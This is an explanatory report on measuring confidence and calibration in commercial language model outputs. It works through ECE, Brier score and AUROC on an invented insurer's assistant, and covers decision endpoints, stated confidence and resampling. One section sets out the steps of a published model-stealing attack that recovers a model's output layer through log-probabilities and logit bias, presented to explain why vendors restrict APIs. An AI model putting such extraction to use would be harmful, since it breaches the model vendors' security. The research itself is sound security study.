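# Measuring uncertainty and reliability in the outputs of commercial language models

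## What counts as an error, and what a confidence score should do

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models, and other firms build them into services that answer customers, summarise contracts or look up medical guidance. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads much like a right one. To tell them apart, researchers who work on uncertainty estimation attach a confidence score to an answer. The score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that should show how likely the answer is to be correct.

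Customers of a commercial model mostly see only the text it returns. A black-box method estimates uncertainty from this text alone, without access to the model's internal numbers. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that this is the only feasible kind of method for many commercial models. They write that a system can use a confidence score to decide when to decline to answer, start an outside check, send the question to a stronger model or pass the case to a person. Someone first has to define what counts as a wrong answer, because the same answer can be wrong by one standard and right by another.

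### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the process on the longer text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising the constant e to the power of each score gives 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A decoder that always takes the most probable token looks up the order every time. A decoder that samples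 according to the probabilities chooses another action in more than a third of runs and denies the request in about one run in fifty. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is by dividing the raw scores before the conversion. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453.

One different token can change a whole answer, because every later token depends on it. A reply that opens with "Yes" will continue differently from one that opens with "Only if".

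Setting the temperature to zero normally makes the decoder take the most probable token each time, but it does not guarantee identical answers. Hydari and Iqbal explain that providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities on several kinds of processor and at several batch sizes, partly supports this. It reports negligible shifts for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant shifts for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Providers also update their models, and a service that looks up documents may retrieve different ones from one day to the next. A test that asks each question once therefore samples only one of the answers the service might give.

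Well-formed sentences are weak evidence of truth because of how a model learns. In its main training, a model fits its probabilities to a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout that text, but a particular person's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

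Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation for why language models generate errors. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to test which statements are valid, by accepting those above some cut-off. They proved that the rate at which a model generates errors is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which this test misclassifies statements. If a person's birthday doesn't appear in the training text, nothing there distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones, so the test can't reliably identify it and the model generates false birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The argument holds even when the training text contains no errors.

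Psychologists have found that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) connects this with the failure of human judges to spot invalid decisions behind fluent explanations. A model's self-reported confidence may not help. In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026), it was negatively related to correctness, and the suggested reason is that it tracked surface fluency. Clumsy text can also be accurate. When larger models turned structured data into sentences in Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, an automatic judge gave them 4.85 out of 5 for faithfulness to the data and 3.53 for fluency, according to *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026).

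### Four things a buyer may want to measure

Researchers usually use the term "hallucination" for any statement that a model presents as fact and that is either false or unsupported by the source it was working from. These are different failures, as an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows. A model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who tests summaries might mark this wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might mark it right. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who counts errors must first specify the reference for what is true, which part of it the model can see, and which source prevails when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer can then be judged true,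 false or unknown, and a single false claim makes the answer a hallucination.

An insurer has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. (The insurer and all figures about it are invented.) An answer is correct if it agrees with the policy wording in force on the day of the question. The model's input does not include all of that wording. Instead, a search step finds passages in the insurer's document store and adds them to the input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A customer asks what excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) applies to a burst pipe. It was £250 under the 2025 booklet but has been £400 since January 2026.

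An answer is factually correct if it agrees with the reference, so "£400" is correct. An answer is grounded if the source documents in the model's input support it. If the search step found only the 2025 booklet, "£250" is grounded and "£400" is not. Repeated answers agree if the model gives the same answer when it is sent the question again. Checking this requires no reference, which makes agreement easy to measure but limits what it can show.

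The remaining quantity is sound abstention, which means that the assistant declines to answer when, and only when, its documents cannot settle the question. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it is useless. The insurer therefore needs separate counts of the unanswerable and the answerable questions that the assistant declined. The benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) treats a cautious answer as free of hallucination, whereas many benchmarks give it the same zero as a wrong answer and so reward guessing.

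An answer can be consistent and still wrong. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a medical exam question about a pregnant woman undergoing a test for Lyme disease, on which two versions of the small open model Llama 3 made the same error. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options, one version kept changing its answer, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark records the two errors as identical, but someone who asked twice would get a warning only from the version whose answer changed.

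Stable errors matter more as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of increasing size and found that errors that varied between draws became much rarer, while errors that kept the same meaning in every draw held steady or increased slightly. Stronger models also tend to repeat their errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), six leading models of 2025 answered 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test five times each. Each model gave five identical answers to between 89% and 95% of the questions, and when it missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times.

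An answer can also be grounded in its source and still be wrong. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the decision under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. An assistant that receives a 2023 memorandum and reports that courts still defer repeats its source accurately but gives an outdated answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals from dated official sources in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly with no document and wrongly after receiving the old one. When given a single outdated document, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without one.

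Four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so the problem was not a general inability to use documents. Dates alone did not help much. But when Ahmed and colleagues stated explicitly when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model in the test switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. For the insurer, this suggests putting an expiry date on every booklet, in words the model can read. It also means that a check for groundedness alone would pass "£250", as would a check for agreement if the assistant gave that figure ten times out of ten.

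### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

Wang and Zhang write U(x) for uncertainty about a question x, and C(x, y) for confidence in a particular answer y. Uncertainty describes the whole spread of answers the model might give. Suppose the insurer sends the burst-pipe question ten times and gets "£400" nine times and "£250" once. Uncertainty about the question is low, but if the customer receives the "£250" answer, confidence in that answer should also be low. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that this combination is more common in text generation than in ordinary classification, because the system usually draws its output at random. A service needs C(x, y) to decide whether to release an answer, while U(x) is more helpful for finding topics on which the assistant is unreliable.

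Uncertainty also has different causes. The same survey gives the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer because the question doesn't name the country. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and further training or better documents can reduce it.

The insurer will encounter both. If a customer who holds a home policy and a travel policy asks, "Am I covered for water damage?", the assistant should ask which policy is meant. If a customer asks about an add-on whose terms are missing from the document store, the insurer should load them. Repeated answers may vary in either case, so the insurer cannot tell from a low score alone which fix is needed.

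### The insurer's 200 answers

The insurer makes factual correctness its main measure. An answer is right if every claim in it matches the wording in force. Awkward phrasing is not an error, and *HalluScore* applies the same rule. The insurer separately counts the questions that the assistant declined. Staff then check 200 answers that already have confidence scores. How the insurer obtained the scores does not matter yet.

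| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap between score and share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 39 | 21 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| All | 200 | 145 | 55 | 0.725 | |

Accuracy is 145 out of 200, or 72.5%. That figure describes the assistant and says nothing about the scores.

A good score has two properties. Discrimination is how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely it matches the real share of correct answers: of the answers scored 0.8, about 80% should be right. The insurer's scores are too high in all three groups, and the excess is largest at the bottom, where answers scored 0.55 are right only 40% of the time. (With 40 answers in that group, the 40% is itself a rough figure.)

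Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the gaps into one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. Half the answers have a gap of 0.05, 30% have a gap of 0.10 and 20% have a gap of 0.15, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.025 + 0.030 + 0.030 = 0.085.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An answer with a confidence score of 0.95 contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 if it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is wrong, so the Brier score heavily penalizes confident errors.

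- Scored 0.95: 90 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.9025 = 9.25
- Scored 0.75: 39 × 0.0625 + 21 × 0.5625 = 14.25
- Scored 0.55: 16 × 0.2025 + 24 × 0.3025 = 10.50

The total is 34, and 34 divided by 200 is 0.170.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The insurer has 145 × 55 = 7,975 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

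- The 90 right answers at 0.95 beat the 45 wrong answers with lower scores (4,050 pairs) and tie with the 10 at 0.95 (900 pairs, worth 450).
- The 39 right answers at 0.75 beat the 24 wrong ones at 0.55 (936 pairs) and tie with the 21 at 0.75 (819 pairs, worth 409.5).
- The 16 right answers at 0.55 beat nothing and tie with 24 (384 pairs, worth 192).

That makes 6,037.5 points out of 7,975, an AUROC of 0.757. The ranking is useful but far from perfect. Ten of the 55 wrong answers have the highest possible score, and if an old booklet is still in the document store, the errors it causes could well be among those ten.

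### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the insurer changes 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the order is the same, so AUROC stays at 0.757. But ECE triples to 0.258, because the scores are now all close to 1 while more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. If every answer instead gets 0.725, the overall accuracy, calibration is perfect and ECE is zero. But AUROC falls to 0.5, because a score that is the same for every answer is useless for finding errors.

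| Scores for the three groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 (original) | 0.757 | 0.085 | 0.170 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.757 | 0.258 | 0.263 |
| 0.725 for every answer | 0.500 | 0 | 0.199 |
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.40 | 0.757 | 0 | 0.161 |

In the last row, each score equals its group's actual accuracy. Recalibration aims for this, but the result needs to be checked on fresh answers. The Brier score improves only from 0.170 to 0.161, so miscalibration accounted for little of it. Most of the rest remains because each group still mixes right and wrong answers, and only a score that separates them better could reduce it. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and separation, but a single Brier figure does not show which of them is poor.

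Real scores can differ in the same way. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared several confidence signals for the model gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. One signal, the agreement between repeated answers, ranked the answers about as well as a combination of signals did. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. But the ECE was 0.30 for agreement and 0.13 for the combination. The correlations are imprecise with so few questions, but a buyer who saw only the correlations would have thought the two scores were nearly equal.

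Which property matters more depends on how the scores are used. If the insurer has staff to review 40 answers in every 200, it needs the scores only to rank the answers, and it would pick the same 40 with any of the three scores that have an AUROC of 0.757. If it wants to release every answer that scores above 0.9, the scores must also match how often the answers are correct. Under the original scores, that rule releases 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. If the scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 instead, it releases all 200, including all 55 errors.

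### The order of the work

The insurer began with the marking rule, and a buyer of a real service should do the same, because every later figure depends on it. The buyer then chooses how to get confidence scores, either from a single answer or from resampling, which means sending the same question several times and comparing the replies. Long answers need scores for separate sentences or claims, and some services add a verification check before release. Next, the buyer tests the scores on marked answers that were not used to build them, and uses the results to set a threshold. When an answer scores below the threshold, the service withholds it, checks it or passes it to a person. A new model version, prompt or set of booklets can make the scores and threshold unreliable, so the buyer has to repeat the test when the product changes. Any published error rate, whether from the buyer or the vendor,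 should state the marking rule behind it.

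## Scores from a single answer: token probabilities, decision endpoints and stated confidence

A service that sends each question to a model only once can still get a confidence score. It can read the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, if the vendor returns them. It can send a question with fixed options to an endpoint (an address that accepts requests from software) that returns a probability instead of text. Or it can use stated confidence, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. All three are cheap, but vendors restrict what their interfaces return, so a buyer can't always choose freely among them.

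### What customers can obtain now

Customers' software sends text and settings to a commercial model through an API (application programming interface) and receives the reply. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A token with a probability of 0.637 has a natural log-probability of −0.451, and a token with a probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0.

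On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. The model supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values of temperature or top_p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). (Top_p limits the decoder to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.) Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists similar limits on the sampling settings for customers who use the model through Amazon's cloud service.

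| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature | Other sampling settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Not supported | No custom value | No custom top_p |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Not mentioned in the release entry | Not mentioned in the release entry | Not mentioned in the release entry |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon | Not mentioned in the model's documentation page | 1.0 or unset | Top_p 0.99 or unset; no top_k |

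The entry for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, refers customers to a migration guide for other changes. If the documentation doesn't mention a setting, the model may or may not accept it, and the rules can differ between versions. A buyer of GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 should therefore send a test request that asks for log-probabilities and sets a temperature. The test takes a minute, and the buyer can repeat it at every upgrade.

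Customers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can't change the temperature, so they can't lower it to make the answers steadier. In the toy support system from the previous section, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the share of runs that take a less probable action from more than a third to about one in eight.

Both models also reason before they answer. Customers cannot turn off thinking in Claude Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra does not support the no-reasoning setting. This reasoning would complicate any score based on token probabilities, even if the vendors returned those probabilities.

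### Why vendors might withhold the numbers

Neither OpenAI's changelog entry nor Amazon's page gives a reason for the limits. Security researchers have shown that log-probabilities reveal facts about the model itself, which is one good reason to restrict them.

To produce the raw scores for its next token, a model multiplies an internal list of d numbers, h, by a large table W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

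z = W h

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while d, the width of the model, may be a few thousand. Every list of raw scores is a combination of the same d columns of W, so an attacker who collects more than d lists from different prompts will find that only d of them are independent. Counting the independent lists gives the attacker d, and further algebra recovers W up to an unknown linear transformation. Log-probabilities are nearly as useful as raw scores, because within each list they differ from the raw scores only by a constant.

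APIs that offered log-probabilities usually returned them for only a few top tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the rest using logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise the raw score of any chosen token. They pushed token after token into the visible top group and worked out the original scores. For less than $20, they recovered the whole table for two small OpenAI models, and found that d was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They estimated that recovering the table for gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

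The table is only one layer of a model, and nobody could rebuild the whole model from it. Carlini and colleagues also described slower attacks that use logit bias without log-probabilities, so withholding log-probabilities does not prevent every attack. Vendors may also have a commercial motive, because a rival that trains a copy on a model's outputs learns more from a full set of probabilities than from the one token the decoder picked. We can only guess whether either concern led to the limits on GPT-6 Astra. The limits also deprive honest customers of a score that requires no extra computation.

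### What a token probability measures

Customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can still read its probabilities, and so can customers of any commercial model whose API returns them. Let x be the question and y an answer made of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product:

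P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Software usually adds the log-probabilities instead, because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

Long answers get low scores under this formula even when the model was sure of every word. An answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, scores 0.59. An answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, scores 0.45. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the length of the answer and convert the average back into a probability:

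S(y | x) = exp( (1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)] )

This length-normalised score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It gives 0.90 to the short answer and 0.98 to the long one.

But averaging can hide the one token that matters. Suppose the insurer's assistant replies with a ten-token sentence that ends in the amount of the excess. (All figures for the insurer are invented.) Nine tokens have a probability of 0.99, but the amount has a probability of 0.50 because the model split its probability between £400 and £250. The product is 0.457, which is low enough to serve as a warning, while the length-normalised score is 0.925. The insurer could look at the amount alone and find the 0.50, but its software would need to identify which token states the key fact, which is easy for sums of money but hard for an explanation of what counts as accidental damage.

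Both formulas score one particular wording, although a fact can have many wordings. Suppose the model would give these replies to the burst-pipe question:

| Reply | Probability | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| "£400" | 0.40 | £400 |
| "The excess is £400" | 0.30 | £400 |
| "You pay the first £400" | 0.20 | £400 |
| "£250" | 0.10 | £250 |

The most probable reply scores only 0.40, although the model gives the £400 figure a total of 0.90 across all its wordings. An answer with many natural phrasings will look more doubtful than one with a single stock phrasing, even if the model is equally sure of both. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings requires collecting several replies and judging which ones mean the same, which is impossible with a single answer.

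Even the total of 0.90 would only describe what the model tends to write. If the search step has found only the 2025 booklet, the model may copy "£250" from it with a probability of 0.99. That score would be a poor guide to whether the customer's excess is £250, even though it accurately describes the model's next token.

When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on that reasoning as well as on the question. Suppose the model compares the two booklets in its reasoning and settles on the wrong one. The reasoning then already contains "£250" when the model writes the amount, so the token will score close to 1. The uncertainty arose earlier, in reasoning that the customer may never see. Mid-range token probabilities can also shift with the processor and the batch size (see the previous section), so a score of about 0.5 may not be exactly repeatable.

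### Endpoints that return a probability

The problem of many wordings disappears if the model must choose from a fixed list. Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, demonstrates this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The prompt offers options labelled A to E, and the software blocks every other token. The model scores all five letters in one pass, whereas a short structured reply in Tahir's example takes eleven, one for each token.

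Blocking tokens outside the list of options changes the probabilities of those that remain. Suppose none of the options fits, and the model gives 0.03 to A, 0.01 to B and the remaining 0.96 to tokens outside the list. Once the software blocks those tokens, the probabilities of A and B must add up to 1, so they become 0.75 and 0.25, which looks like moderate confidence in A. Adding an option such as "none of these" lets the model assign probability to the case where no other option fits. Tahir warns that, without further training, such numbers probably reflect confidence in the next token rather than the chance that the answer is correct.

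Two commercial products now offer probabilities for fixed questions. TypeSafe, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, released a model called Jev in September 2026. OpenAI opened its Decisions API for testing on 6 October and to all customers on 22 October. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says it is for "questions with bounded answers", such as where to route a request. Other companies have released similar models, usually called decision models.

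Willison (2026) points out in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that both products take the same three types of question. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives a worked example for Jev, in which a customer complains that a payout has failed for the third time in a week and that two contractors need their money by Friday.

| Type of question | Name in Jev | Name in OpenAI's API | Example | Jev's result |
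|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Noul | Predicate | Does the customer need a reply today? | Yes, 0.89 |
| One of several options | Choice | Choice | Which team should handle this? | Billing, 0.97 |
| A level on a scale | Score | Score | How frustrated is the customer? | Frustrated, 0.66; expected level 2.34 |

"Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the name of the probability distribution for events with two outcomes. The expected level in the last row is an average weighted by probability. If calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, then a probability of 0.66 for frustrated and 0.34 for angry gives 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34. A buyer who wants to know how sure the model is about the customer's mood needs the 0.66 probability for frustrated, because the expected level is not a confidence score.

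The insurer could turn the burst-pipe question into a choice between £250, £400 and "the documents do not settle this". Many customer questions won't fit such a list. For these, the insurer could have a larger model draft the answer, then send the question, the passages and the draft to a decision endpoint and ask it whether the passages support the draft, yes or no. The endpoint returns the decision model's estimate of how likely it is that they do. This estimate can be wrong, and it doesn't measure how sure the larger model was.

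Such checks cost very little. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and one request can carry up to 400 questions. If a question, its passages and a draft answer total 2,000 tokens, a dollar pays for 5,000 checks, or almost 12,000 at Jev's price of $0.042 per million tokens.

### What the makers claim about calibration

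TypeSafe makes the stronger claim, in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), that every answer comes with calibrated probabilities. It attributes this to a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a reward or penalty for each output. The usual reward for a right answer does not train a model to report doubt, but a penalty can be designed to do so.

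The Brier score is a simple example of such a penalty (TypeSafe's own formula may differ). Suppose that an answer is right with probability q and the model reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The average penalty is smallest when p equals q. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so a model that exaggerates does worse. Training with such a penalty can produce good calibration on the training questions, but this may not carry over to a customer's questions.

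Almeida also says "calibrated" means that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, but that is discrimination, which a badly calibrated score can also have. According to the announcement, Jev "can't" hallucinate. It can't write a sentence or invent an option, but it can pick the wrong option and give it a high probability, which has the same effect on the insurer's customer.

Molas (2026) objects in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no vendor can promise calibration to every customer, because calibration depends on the customer's data as well as the model. Two companies that send the same message with the same question get the same number, which may be right for one and wrong for the other.

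Suppose a decision model is calibrated on a set of messages of which half are complaints. Of the messages it scores at 0.7, 70% are complaints, which is odds of 7:3, or 2.33. At the insurer only one message in ten is a complaint, but complaints and other messages look just as they did in the first set. The odds that a message is a complaint, before anyone reads it, have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9. The odds for a message scored 0.7 therefore also fall by a factor of nine, from 2.33 to 0.26, so only about 21% of those messages are complaints, even though the ranking of the messages has not changed.

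A customer could describe its own mix of messages in the request, and the model might then lower its numbers, but not necessarily by the right amount. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on the customer's own labelled examples. That seems right, and an outside test supports it. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) found that answers scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were correct 44% of the time. This miscalibration also makes the common cut-off of 0.5 arbitrary, and in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) warn against using that cut-off unchecked.

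OpenAI describes a predicate more modestly, as an estimate of the probability that a condition is true. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* quotes customers on speed, cost and accuracy, but none reports how well the probabilities matched the outcomes. Box, a document-storage company, tested the API on 30 certificates of insurance and found it as accurate as OpenAI's ordinary API and about five times as fast. Box sends cases with lower confidence to human reviewers. Thirty cases are too few to reveal a difference of a few percentage points in accuracy, let alone to show whether answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

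A decision model also gives no reasons. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) put the question "Good city?" to Jev for each city in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jev ranked Cupertino first and East Palo Alto last, but its output didn't show which features of the names or places had produced the ranking. An ordinary model can write a justification, though Willison notes that it may not be accurate. The lack of reasons makes flagged answers harder for the insurer's reviewers to check, because a score of 0.42 doesn't show them which clause to look up.

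### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence works with any model that can follow an instruction, including those whose vendors return no probabilities. It comes in several forms.

In the simplest, the prompt asks for an answer and a single number between 0 and 1. The assistant might return "£400" and 0.9.

The prompt can instead ask for several candidate answers, each with its own stated confidence. The assistant might return "£400" with 0.70, "£250" with 0.25 and "another amount" with 0.05. The service then has the alternatives before it relies on the highest-scoring one, and the insurer's staff can see which mistake to look for. The numbers don't have to add up to 1. If the model gives 0.9 for £400 and 0.4 for £250, the software can divide each by their sum, 1.3, to get 0.69 and 0.31.

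Hedging words are the third form of stated confidence. If a reply begins "It is probably £400", software or another model can convert "probably" into a number. People read these words differently, so the conversion needs a fixed table or a fixed judge. The insurer should also check its own style instructions, because telling the assistant to sound friendly and definite will remove the words that the score depends on.

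In every form, the model writes its confidence one token at a time, like the rest of its text. The number is therefore randomly sampled, and at a temperature of 1 the same question may produce 0.9 on one run and 0.7 on another. Some methods average the number over repeated answers for this reason. The stated number is also not a readout of the token probabilities described above, so a model may write "0.9" after an amount to which it gave a probability of 0.5.

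Early results were still encouraging. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the chat models of the day, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on sets of factual questions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities for their answers, and often cut expected calibration error by about half. Asking for several candidate answers before the number improved calibration further. Stated confidence probably did better because the later training that turns a model into an assistant distorts its token probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were very well calibrated before that training and clearly worse after it.

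These were relative improvements over a poor alternative. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models were typically overconfident when they stated a number, and that most of the numbers lay between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Such bunching hurts the ranking as well as the calibration. Suppose that the assistant had written its own scores for the insurer's 200 answers:

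| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 180 | 137 | 43 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |

ECE is 0.21, compared with 0.085 for the scores in the previous section. AUROC is 0.58, compared with 0.757, because in three quarters of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the two answers have tied scores. A score of 0.80 is informative, since most of the answers that received it are wrong, but only 12 of the 55 errors received it. The insurer can't use the scores to sort the other 180 answers.

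*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers 80 open and closed models, with and without reasoning, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and the study compared token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging words, each taken from a single answer. Hedging words did best on both calibration and discrimination.

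This result is useful to buyers because hedging words need no special access. Tao and colleagues also found that the more accurate models did not always have the more reliable scores, and that good calibration did not guarantee a good ranking of errors. Scores were better on reasoning questions than on questions that mainly tested knowledge. The insurer's questions are neither kind, since most are about what a supplied document states, and the answers are sentences instead of option letters. The study gives the insurer a reason to try hedging words first, but the insurer can't expect to reproduce its figures. Results can also be much worse in other settings, as they were for stated confidence in the Arabic medical test in the previous section.

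Vendors can train models to state their confidence more accurately, much as TypeSafe has trained Jev. Yax and colleagues (September 2026) found that the trained confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on questions further away it tracked only how consistently the model gave the same answer.

An insurer's booklets are private and change every year, so many of its questions are probably far from any vendor's training data. If the finding holds there, a stated confidence of 0.95 means little more than that the assistant would give the same answer again. Stated confidence would still help to flag amounts that the model is guessing, because guesses vary. But the assistant might repeat the £250 from the old booklet ten times out of ten, and the customer would then get the wrong figure with high stated confidence.

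## Resampling: asking the same question several times

Resampling works with every commercial model, because it needs only the text of the answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong or the question has more than one reading. If they all agree, they may still be wrong, and the more often the model repeats the same error, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right.

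### Drawing and grouping the answers

The service sends the model the same instructions, question and documents (if any) K times. Each request starts a new conversation so that no answer can influence the next. The service's own software must not return a stored copy of the first answer.

The insurer also has to decide whether to run its document search once or K times. If it searches once and reuses the passages, any differences between the answers come from the model. If it searches again each time, the test is closer to what customers get, but differences are harder to trace because they can come from the search or the model.

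Suppose a customer asks how long a house can stand empty before the policy stops covering water damage. (All figures for the insurer are invented.) The assistant answers ten times. Seven answers give 30 days, two give 60 days, and one states there is no limit. The seven 30-day answers are worded differently, so software that only compares character strings would treat them as different answers.

Most methods therefore group answers that entail each other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A separate model, often small enough for the buyer to run, estimates whether each answer entails the other. "Cover stops after 30 days" and "You are covered for the first 30 days" entail each other, so they go in the same group. "Cover stops after 30 days and the excess is £400" entails both of those answers, but neither entails it, so it starts a new group.

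Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a shortcut: the software compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group and opens a new group if none matches. This takes fewer comparisons, but the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

Some methods instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists, but a sentence about 30 days and the same sentence about 60 days also have similar lists. When the key fact is an amount or a date, the insurer would do better to extract it and compare the values directly.

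### Three scores from the same groups

The simplest score is the majority share. If n of the K answers are in the largest group, then

C = n / K

and the example gives 7/10 = 0.70. Researchers call the practice of returning the most common answer self-consistency, or majority voting. As Ding notes, its original purpose was to make answers more accurate, and people only later began to use the share as a confidence score.

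Another score skips the grouping and works with pairs. Let s(i, j) be the probability that answers i and j entail each other, averaged over the two directions. The uncertainty is one minus the average over all K² ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself:

U = 1 − (1/K²) × Σ s(i, j)

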